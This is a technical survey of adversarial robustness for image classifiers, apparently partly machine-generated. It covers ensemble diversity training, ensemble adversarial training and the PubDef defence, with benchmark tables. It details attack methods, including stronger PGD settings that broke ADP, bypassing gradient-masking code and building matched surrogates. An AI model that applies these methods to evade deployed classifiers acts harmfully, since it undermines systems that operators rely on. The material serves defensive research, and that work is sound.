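The two linear classifiers with 100 weights each can also serve as a small ensemble. Suppose 60 of their weights have matching signs. An attack on the first classifier lowers its score from 5 to −5 but leaves the second at 3, so it doesn't transfer. The attacker can instead target both classifiers by changing only the 60 inputs where the signs match. Each score then falls by 6, to −1, and both classifiers give the wrong label.

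At this budget, an attack on one classifier also fools the other only if more than 75 signs match, but a joint attack fools both if more than 50 match. An ensemble that gives no answer when its members disagree would stop the first attack but not the second. An ensemble that averages its members' scores would fail under either attack, because the first attack's scores of −5 and 3 also average −1.

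Experiments should measure separately how often an attack on one member fools another and how often an attack makes the whole ensemble wrong. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) warn in *LOTOS* that a low rate of transfer between members doesn't necessarily mean the ensemble is robust. How often attacks fool the whole ensemble also depends on whether the attacker has its weights or must prepare the attack on surrogate models outside it.

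### Varying the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method, adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), which trains the members of an ensemble to disagree about which wrong answers are plausible. In the paper's ideal solution, every member gives the correct class the same high probability, but no two members spread the remaining probability over the same wrong classes. For a photograph of a dog, one member might favour car, frog and ship among the wrong classes, and another plane, truck and cat. A perturbation that pushes the first member towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the second towards it too.

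For *K* members, the training loss on an image *x* with label *y* is

$$L_{ADP} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} CE(f_k(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar f(x)) \;-\; \beta \log \det(M^{T}M)$$

*CE* is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. *H* is the entropy of the members' average prediction, which rises as the probability spreads over more classes. Each column of *M* holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when two are identical. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes both the entropy and the determinant up. Pang and colleagues proved that the determinant term has no effect on the best solution unless the entropy term is present.

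The ADP experiments used ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, ADP raised robust accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. The ensemble's error on clean images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member's own error rose a little.

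The entropy term alone accounted for 19.8 of the 25 points, bringing robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 to 43.2%. This term acts much like label smoothing, a common way of making a classifier less confident. The determinant, which is the explicit diversity penalty, contributed only about 5 points. Diversity could still be the cause of the larger gain, because Pang and colleagues observed that the entropy term also made the members more diverse.

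Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked the released ADP ensemble with the same budget of 0.01. They suspected that ten steps were too few. One warning sign was that the diverse ensemble had outscored an adversarially trained one under a similar attack at a budget of 0.02, by 31.0% to 27.8% in the original results. Their attack became stronger in stages:

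| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ten-step attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The ensemble had seemed robust mainly because the original attacks stopped too early. Running the same kind of attack for longer, with larger steps, caused most of the drop in accuracy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had expected standard attacks to work, and the ADP loss contains nothing that obviously hides gradients.

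Two other ensembles failed in the same study. The first trained each member on a different split of the classes into two groups, so that the members' answers formed an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Its implementation applied a series of functions that made the gradients numerically unstable, and an attack that bypassed these functions reduced accuracy to under 5%. The second, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. A 100-step attack on the average of the networks' probabilities, rather than the majority vote itself, reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget.

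In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported a related failure in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It combines predictions from several layers of one network, applied to noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise and the way the defence combined predictions masked the gradients, and that adaptive attacks removed most of the robustness Fort and Lakshminarayanan had measured. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) treats such failures as part of a longer pattern. That pattern includes seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, which relied on obscured gradients and which adaptive attacks defeated.

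These were white-box attacks, but ADP was also designed to reduce transfer. In its original test, at a budget of 0.05, attacks on one member fooled the others less often than in an ordinary ensemble. The re-attack doesn't contradict that result, because members can resist each other's adversarial examples and still all misclassify an image made to fool them together, as in the linear example.

### Separating gradients and features

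The theory of gradient alignment suggests acting on the gradients themselves. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add a penalty called gradient alignment loss (GAL). If *gᵢ* is the gradient of member *i*'s loss with respect to the image, the training loss for *N* members is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} CE(f_i(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

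The second term is a smooth approximation of the highest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients, so it falls as the most closely aligned gradients move apart. This penalty works poorly with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative signals to zero and so leaves many zeros in the gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore used a leaky version that lets a small part of each negative signal through.

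They describe a cosine of −1 as the ideal for two members, since anything that raises one loss would then lower the other. Larger ensembles can't reach it, because three or more gradients can't all point in opposite directions. With five members, the lowest cosine that every pair can share is −0.25. Perpendicular gradients still allow a joint attack. If two members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step halfway between them raises each loss at 71% of the maximum rate. The rate falls to 58% with three such gradients and to 1/√*N* with *N*, so adding members makes a joint attack harder, but only slowly.

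Unlike the main ADP experiments, Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests used transfer attacks from outside the defended ensemble. The attacker trained a separate ensemble of five networks with the same architecture and training data. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of ResNet-20 networks under a ten-step attack with momentum.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.03 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.09 |
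|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Training on attacks from a fixed outside model | 87.9% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

GAL raised robust accuracy by almost 40 points at the smaller budget, but by only about 5 at the larger one. For an ensemble of small convolutional networks, the gain at the larger budget was 0.1 points. One would expect this if the penalty separates gradients close to the original image but not further away. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to extend the effect by adding noisy images to the training set of the diverse ensembles. They don't describe doing the same for the ordinary ensembles, so the noise may account for part of the gain.

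Training on attacks from an outside model outperformed GAL at both budgets and lost less clean accuracy. Adding GAL to this training gave more robustness than either method alone, but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The most important missing test is against an attacker who also trains surrogates with GAL. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that diverse surrogates might produce stronger transfer attacks, but left that experiment to later work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues caution more generally that the best transfer attacks they knew of typically succeeded less than half the time, so such attacks could seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

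TRS pushes the members' gradients towards perpendicular directions and penalises large gradients to keep each member smooth. The smoothness penalty, which made a large difference in the MNIST test described earlier, should correct GAL's weakness at larger budgets.

TRS has done less well on colour photographs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used it to train ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, then attacked them with adversarial examples made on surrogate models outside the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble scored 30.8% and an ordinary ensemble scored 30.3% in what appears to be the same test. On CIFAR-100, TRS scored 12.3% and the ordinary ensemble 15.2%. When the ensembles used the DLA architecture instead, TRS scored 31.2% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary training 26.7%. They used TRS with its default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

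DVERGE (2020) targets non-robust features instead of gradients. It finds slight changes to an image that one member treats as features of another class, and trains the other members to label the altered image correctly. The aim is for each member to keep some non-robust features without any two depending on the same ones. This approach follows from the feature account of transfer. DVERGE did best of these four methods in the later comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues described below.

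### Smooth members and transfer between them

LOTOS, the method behind the perpendicular layers in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, acts on the members' weights. Each convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix that stretches some input directions more than others, and an attacker benefits most from the directions it stretches most. LOTOS first limits how far any layer can stretch its input, then penalises a member for responding strongly to the directions that the corresponding layer of another member stretches most.

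Let *A* and *B* be the matrices of two corresponding layers, with *vᵢ* and *v′ᵢ* the directions that each stretches most, in order. The penalty for this pair is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \Big[\max\big(0, \|A v'_i\|_2 - m\big) + \max\big(0, \|B v_i\|_2 - m\big)\Big]$$

where *m* is the length that the method tolerates and the *w* are weights that don't increase with *i*. Training adds the average of *S* over all pairs and layers to the classification loss. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved that, for simple convolutional layers, controlling the single most stretched direction also limits the response to the next few. They accordingly set *k* = 1. They also found that applying the penalty to the first layer alone reduced transfer between members about as much as applying it to all the convolutional layers, which makes it possible to mix architectures.

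The first step, limiting the stretch, lowers each member's Lipschitz constant. It made the individual networks more robust but increased the rate of transfer between them. This seems to conflict with TRS's argument for smooth members, though much of the disagreement comes from a difference in measurement.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks fooling the first model that also fool the second. The TRS bounds concern the probability that an attack fools both. Smoothing can raise the transfer rate while lowering this probability, because fewer attacks fool the first model. Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 images against an ordinary network. Of these, 900 fool it, and 450 of those 900 also fool a second network. The transfer rate is 50%, and 45% of the images fool both networks. With smoother networks, perhaps only 500 images fool the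 first, and 350 of those also fool the second. The transfer rate rises to 70%, but only 35% of the images fool both.

The theoretical argument in *LOTOS* is also consistent with this reading. If each model's loss can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, an attack within a budget of ε changes each loss by at most *L*ε, so the gap between the two losses can grow by at most 2*L*ε. A small *L* makes the models behave alike on adversarial examples, but both may be classifying those examples correctly.

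The results for the ensemble as a whole are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, limiting the stretch raised a three-member ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy against attacks from surrogate models outside the ensemble from 30.3% to 35.2%, even though it increased transfer between members. Adding the orthogonality penalty raised accuracy only to 36.3%. Limiting the stretch, the step that LOTOS was meant to correct, therefore produced most of the reported 6-point improvement.

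Better evidence for the penalty comes from larger ensembles, in a separate test where all the starting scores were lower:

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Limited stretch | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Nine ordinary networks were hardly more robust than one. If all nine learn nearly the same weaknesses, averaging their answers can't remove them. With LOTOS, each added network did improve robustness, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that deliberate diversity can matter. The penalty also helped when combined with TRS. Adding only the stretch limit to TRS raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.8% to 35.9%, while adding all of LOTOS raised it to 41.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, TRS with LOTOS raised robust accuracy from 12.3%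 to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. The main tests used surrogates both with and without the stretch limit. This is fairer than using only ordinary surrogates, but it still omits an attacker who uses LOTOS.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, go further and argue that less smooth victims resist transfer better. They use a version of the TRS upper bound in which the victim has its own smoothness constant. Other things being equal, a less smooth victim raises this bound, so their argument works only if less smooth networks also have gradients that align less with the surrogate's, by enough to compensate.

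The experiments do show an effect from lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. A small rate tends to leave the network less smooth. The experiments tested CIFAR-10 networks against a recent transfer attack, prepared on ten surrogates of various architectures, with a budget of 8/255. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy was 0% for a single network and for ordinary ensembles of three, five and seven. At 0.0001, it was 48% for one network and 52% for an ensemble of seven, so nearly all the gain came from the lower learning rate rather than the additional networks. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83% for the single network and from 96% to 87% for the ensemble of seven.

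Splitting the training data had a much larger effect. Zimmer and Karame gave each member a separate share of the images, and at the usual learning rate they obtained the following results:

| Members, each with its own share of the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 92% | 7% |
| Five | 89% | 45% |
| Seven | 86% | 63% |

The ensemble used no diversity penalty. The weak result for three members agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 finding that disjoint training sets didn't stop transfer between two networks. The improvement with more members may come from differences between their shares of the training data, or from each member learning from so few images that its weaknesses are unusual. The ten surrogates used default training settings, so an attacker who copied the defender's data-splitting method might do considerably better.

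Lowering the learning rate also reduced the single network's accuracy under a query-based attack limited to 500 queries, from 26% to 13%. The best tuned ensemble with separate data shares reached 62% under transfer and 44% under queries. Based on the differences that Zimmer and Karame report, adversarial training reached about 69% and 68%, with similar clean accuracy. Adversarial training shrinks a network's gradients and so makes it smoother in at least one sense, which is evidence against roughness as a general way to resist transfer. A rough loss surface seems to help mostly when the attacker's surrogates are smooth and the victim has no stronger defence.

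### What diversity adds to adversarial training

If every member is robust on its own, a joint attack has to do more than find a weakness they share. Pang and colleagues tested ADP with adversarial training and reported a gain from 32.8% to 36.2% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.02. The gain is doubtful because they used the same kind of ten-step attack that had made ADP alone look more robust than it was.

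A more recent comparison uses stronger tests. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks with several methods, adding adversarial training to ADP, GAL and TRS. They attacked the ensembles using the members' own weights, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The tests included a 20-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses queries.

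They also proposed their own method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). The perturbations used in training come from the gradient of the whole ensemble, so the members practise against joint attacks. Each member also pays special attention to images on which the other two disagree, since its own answer may decide the result there. For member *a*, with *x′* the altered image and *h* the probability that a member assigns to the correct class, the loss is

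$$L_a = CE(f_a(x'), y) + \mu\, e^{\mu |h_b(x') - h_c(x')|}\, \|f_a(x') - f_a(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, e^{\lambda |h_b(x) - h_c(x)|}\, \|f_a(x) - y\|^2$$

The second term keeps member *a*'s answer stable when the image changes, and the third keeps its answer on clean images close to the correct one. The exponentials give more weight to images on which the other members disagree. With μ = 5, if the other members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, the image counts about 55 times as much in the second term as one on which they agree.

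| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| Adversarial training on joint attacks, with no added term | 85.51% | 56.36% | Not reported |
| CEAT (λ = 1, μ = 5) | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The fifth row comes from a separate experiment in which Li and colleagues removed parts of their loss one at a time. Plain adversarial training on joint attacks scored more than 7 points higher under PGD than any of the four diversity methods, and its clean accuracy was at least as high. The comparison is confounded, because the members shared one optimiser in the ADP, GAL and TRS runs but had separate ones in the plain version. DVERGE also used separate optimisers, but its members trained on attacks against individual networks.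 The results also come from a group promoting a rival method. Even so, they provide no evidence that a diversity penalty improves on ordinary adversarial training done well.

CEAT gained about 3 points over that version. When Li and colleagues kept the two stability terms but dropped the exponentials, PGD accuracy was 58.43%, so cooperation between members added less than a point. The rest of the gain came from stability penalties that a developer could apply to a single network. Although CEAT doesn't train its members to differ, Li and colleagues found that attacks on one member fooled the others less often than under the diversity methods. This is partly because robust members resist adversarial examples in general.

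Adding the stability terms to the older methods also raised their AutoAttack scores, from 36.05% to 42.97% for ADP and from 39.06% to 45.74% for TRS. DVERGE improved less, from 44.27% to 47.26%. No outside group appears to have tested CEAT with an attack designed specifically against it, and the history of ADP is a reason to wait for such a test before trusting CEAT's results. AutoAttack does at least include methods that don't depend on the attacked model's gradients.

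### Computation and larger images

Most diversity penalties add little computation compared with training the ensemble. ADP lengthened each pass through the training data from 204 to 227 seconds for five networks, and from 692 to 744 seconds for twenty. For each network, LOTOS adds about as much computation as processing one extra image per batch for every other member, which is negligible for small ensembles. GAL adds more computation because training has to differentiate gradients, and the number of pairs of networks grows from 3 with three members to 36 with nine.

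Running several networks adds even more computation. An ensemble of nine needs nine times the computation of one member for every answer. With ten-step adversarial training, a three-member ensemble also needs about 33 network gradients per batch, compared with 11 for a single network. Li and colleagues obtained an AutoAttack score of 53.16% with four members, against 51.75% with three, and noted that the extra network significantly increased training time. A developer could use the same resources to train one larger network instead, and none of these experiments compares an ensemble with a single network that uses the same total computation.

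All the gains from diversity penalties described here come from experiments on MNIST or CIFAR, whose images are at most 32 by 32 pixels. Zimmer and Karame ran experiments on ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs, but they studied training settings rather than diversity penalties.

ADP has difficulty with large numbers of classes because it works by rearranging the probability left over for wrong answers. Pang and colleagues observed a smaller benefit on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy at a budget of 0.005 rose only from 26.6% to 32.1%. In their ideal solution, if every member gives the correct class 90%, each of three members would assign about 3.3% to each wrong class it favours on CIFAR-10, but each of five members would assign only 0.05% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suggest rescaling the predictions during training to compensate. GAL, TRS and LOTOS don't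 depend on the number of classes in this way, but adding LOTOS to a TRS ensemble lowered clean accuracy by 6 points on 100 classes, compared with less than 2 on ten.

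## Controlled experiments: training one model on attacks from many others

In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, training on attacks from a fixed outside model worked better than the diversity penalty. A developer can train a single network the same way, and it takes no more compute to run than an undefended one, but the difficulty is choosing the outside models.

### False robustness from single-step training

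The method was developed to fix an earlier one. Many-step adversarial training required a great deal of computation on ImageNet, so Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3 network on single-step attacks towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy under that attack rose from 30.4% to 73.4% at a maximum perturbation of 16/256.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that much of this gain was illusory. The same attack prepared on an ordinary Inception v4 network cut accuracy to 63.7%, which was lower than when the attacker used the target network's own gradients. When they used half the allowed perturbation for a random step before the gradient step, accuracy fell to 35.2%.

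The network being trained helps generate the attacks it trains on, so it can lower its loss on the attacked images either by withstanding strong attacks or by causing weak ones to be generated. Suppose an attacker can change one number by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss is 3 at +1 and 0 at −1. A tiny ridge in the loss just below the starting point makes the loss at that point slope upwards towards −1. A single-step attack therefore moves to −1, where the loss is 0, and misses the loss of 3 at +1. A random first step gets the attacker past the ridge.

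Measurements on the Inception network are consistent with this explanation. On an ordinary network, a single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a many-step attack did. After single-step training, that share fell to 7%. The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but they no longer pointed in a direction useful to the single-step attack.

### Attacks from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training takes most of the attack-making away from the network in training. Despite the name, the finished defence is one network.

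The defender collects a few trained networks and keeps them fixed while training a new one. For each batch of training images, the procedure picks one network at random from the fixed ones and the new one, computes single-step attacks on it, and replaces half the batch with the attacked images. The new network is trained to label every image correctly. With two fixed networks, about one batch in three uses attacks computed on the new network itself, but training can't weaken the attacks computed on the fixed ones. The defender can also compute the fixed networks' gradients once and reuse them.

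Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proved a modest guarantee for this procedure by treating each source as a separate distribution of data. If the network resists the attacks in training, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, provided that attack is not much stronger on average than those in training. The guarantee depends mostly on this last condition, which a defender can't check in advance.

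They prepared five kinds of attack on each of three networks not used in training, and on the three combined. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these 20 attacks, again at a budget of 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | White-box, single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
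| Inception v3, two fixed models | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Training on attacks from fixed models raised accuracy against transfer attacks by about 7 points for both architectures and slightly reduced clean accuracy. A third fixed model added only 0.6 points and left the network far weaker against attacks computed from its own gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from generating attacks independently of the network being trained, and much less from the variety of sources.

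They also counted perpendicular adversarial directions around 500 images, stopping at 100 per image. An ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images. After the model was trained on attacks from fixed models, only a small fraction of images had a large adversarial space around them. A successful defence should have this effect if the theory of overlapping subspaces is correct.

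The networks were still about as vulnerable as the single-step version to white-box attacks with a random start or several steps. The test behind the last column was also easier than a current one would be. Its strongest transfer attacks were single-step, because the many-step attacks of the time transferred badly. Attackers have since added momentum and random resizing to make many-step attacks transfer better.

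### The 2017 competition and its aftermath

A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested defences against attacks that their designers hadn't chosen. The Inception ResNet network from the table finished first of 70 defences in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on the attacked images and 97.9% on the clean ones. The next defence scored 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images.

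Its designers then published the network, and most of the leading teams in the final built on it. The winner used a denoising method and also averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks reduced this to 11.8%. The team with the best worst-case result randomly changed each image before passing it to the published network. Its accuracy never fell below 53.6%, even under attacks designed using that network's weights.

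Stronger attacks soon defeated the additions. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested the winner's denoiser and the second-placed team's random resizing in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. One of their attacks estimates the gradient by trying small random changes, so it works even when the true gradient is missing or useless. At a budget of only 2/255, the denoiser's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%, and random resizing's fell from 36% to under 1%.

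These attackers could probe the defended model itself, so the figures don't overturn the transfer results. Uesato and colleagues name ensemble adversarial training and the denoiser as real progress against attackers who can't see the model. Because of these two findings, later work on transfer has had to address how much robustness is worth if it holds only against such attackers.

### An attacker with only public models

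Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues built *PubDef* because they believe robustness against outsiders is very valuable. They argue that research has concentrated on an unrealistically powerful attacker, and that defending against this attacker lowers clean accuracy so much that few operators would accept it.

The assumed attacker has full access to every public model for the task and can attack any of them with known methods. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a network, because the data isn't available or the work would cost more than the attack would earn. They can submit one or more finished adversarial examples but can't run a query-based attack, which the operator is supposed to detect or limit. They don't know the victim model's weights or training set.

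The attacker now has a finite list of attacks, each pairing a source model with an algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender tries to raise accuracy and the attacker tries to lower it. In the simple version, the defender trains one network per attack and picks which to deploy. Suppose there are two networks, and each scores 95% against the attack it was trained on and 50% against the other. A defender who always deploys the same network gets 50%, because the attacker will use the other attack. Choosing by coin toss raises the average to 72.5%, whichever attack is used. With four real source models and one algorithm, the best mixed strategy, which sets the probability of deploying each network, gave 73.0% accuracy.

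A defender who trains one network on all the attacks does much better. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}),y\big)\Big]$$

where *xᵢ* is the image altered by attack *i* and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. The altered images don't depend on the network's own parameters θ, and this is the main difference from ordinary adversarial training. With equal weights, the single network scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of the four attacks. No known method finds the best weights efficiently, but on the smaller datasets it was enough to pick one attack at random at each training step.

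Training is also relatively fast, because the attacks need to be prepared only once. If one pass of ordinary adversarial training takes time *T*, preparation takes about 16*T* and each later pass about 0.2*T*. Fifty passes, including preparation, therefore take about 26*T*, compared with 50*T* for ordinary adversarial training.

### Three or four source models

Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by how they had been trained: normally, adversarially under the ℓ∞ norm, adversarially under the ℓ2 norm, or for resistance to corruptions such as blur. They took one source model from each group for CIFAR-10, but used only three sources for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because ℓ2-trained models were hard to find. They started with the most robust model in each specialised group and an arbitrary normally trained one, trained the defence, and attacked it with adversarial examples from all the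 public models. If attacks from another model in a group were much more effective than those from the chosen one, they used that model instead.

Which public models are used for training matters more than how many. On CIFAR-10, training on 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of 4 raised robust accuracy by only about a point and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. Picking one model at random from each group gave an average robust accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 88.6% for the chosen four. Picking models at random regardless of group gave an average of 62.9%, lower than ordinary adversarial training.

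Leaving out one group shows why:

| Sources used in training (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without the normal model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without the ℓ∞-trained model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without the ℓ2-trained model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-trained model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In every case the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Protection spreads unevenly between groups. A network trained only on attacks from an ℓ2-trained source scored over 80% against the ℓ∞ group, while training on an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group.

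This finding qualifies the 2017 conclusion that variety adds little. Adding a model of a kind the pool lacks can add 30 points, while another model of a kind already in the pool hardly helps. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used only ordinary ImageNet networks as their fixed models, so they couldn't have seen this difference.

### Accuracy against 264 attacks

The main test combined 24 public source models, half of them trained for robustness, with 11 attack algorithms. The next table gives accuracy under the one of these 264 combinations that lowered it most. The adversarially trained networks are the best public ones with the same architecture as the PubDef network.

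| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust | ImageNet: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef's robust accuracy was nearly 27 points higher than that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was more than 15 points higher. None of the ensemble experiments described earlier improved both by as much. The comparison somewhat favours PubDef, since its designers built it for this attacker and the adversarially trained networks have to withstand a stronger one. An operator who faces only this attacker would still be right to prefer PubDef.

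The scores also cover only attackers who use the same combination for every image. An attacker who submitted several versions of an image, each made with a different combination, might do better, because different attacks can fool the network on different images.

PubDef trains on one algorithm, PGD, so nearly all the 264 attacks were new to it in some respect:

| Source model | Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
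|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Used in training | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| New | Used in training | 90.3% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Used in training | New | 90.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| New | New | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

New source models alone lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while new attack algorithms lowered it more, by nearly 8 points on ImageNet. These results are encouraging, but the "new" models weren't entirely unseen, because their attacks had guided the choice of training sources. That selection process replaced one training source each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 column is the clearest evidence of resistance to unfamiliar sources.

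Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the 264 attacks resemble one another more than researchers had assumed. Perturbations made on different ℓ2-trained source models had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, which is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. But the average for normally trained source models was only 0.04, and PubDef resists those attacks too, so a shared direction can't fully explain its robustness.

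### Does the defence depend on secrecy?

A PGD attack with enough steps and access to the network's weights reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef still has adversarial examples, but attackers don't find them by attacking the public models.

Uesato and colleagues had already given this property a name and a measure. Let *L*(θ) be a model's average loss when an ideal attacker finds the worst change within the budget for every image, and let *L̂*(θ, *f*) be its loss against a particular attacker *f*. Then

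$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

A highly obscure model has many adversarial examples that *f* fails to find. Uesato and colleagues also express obscurity as a gap in accuracy. By that measure, PubDef's gap on CIFAR-10 is 88.6 points, which is all of its robust accuracy. They warn that a transfer attack's success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, so a good score may show only that the tester chose a poor surrogate. They also want operators to know before deployment whether a model can fail badly, which a test with weak surrogates can't show.

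Sitawarin and colleagues accept that the network fails under white-box attack and rely on protections besides training. The operator keeps the weights on its own servers, returns only the final label, limits the number of queries and watches for suspicious patterns. Training then needs to stop only the attack that these measures miss. The researchers say PubDef is unsuitable for software that runs on a customer's device, where an attacker can extract the weights.

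This answer is reasonable for weights and queries, but it leaves out an attacker who builds a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, have people or the victim model label it, and perhaps bypass the defence. But PubDef's code, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are all public, so someone with a modest computing budget could train their own PubDef network and attack that. The 24 test sources include no such network.

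The assumption that attackers can't train their own models is also least plausible for the tasks in these experiments. Public models are most common for tasks with plenty of public data, and an attacker who can download 24 classifiers can usually download the images they were trained on. The assumption is more plausible when an operator has unusual private data, but fewer public models will then exist for either side to use.

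A defence can reasonably rely on secrecy, as passwords do. But an operator can replace a stolen password in minutes, and an attacker can't approximate one by training on similar data. A defence that relies on hidden weights therefore needs evidence that attacks developed on close imitations of the model also fail.

### Surrogates that match the victim's defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much a better-matched surrogate helps. They used nine attacks and 181 public models, of which 18 served as surrogates and the rest as victims. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. For each combination, they recorded how many points of accuracy the victim lost, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Here are the averages over all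 nine attacks:

| Victim | Loss with undefended surrogate | Loss with defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate and the victim were both defended or both undefended, even though the two models' defences often differed in detail. Matching helped strong attacks more than average ones. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the most damaging attack with an undefended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and the most damaging with a defended one lowered it by 17.2. How robust the defended surrogate was made little difference.

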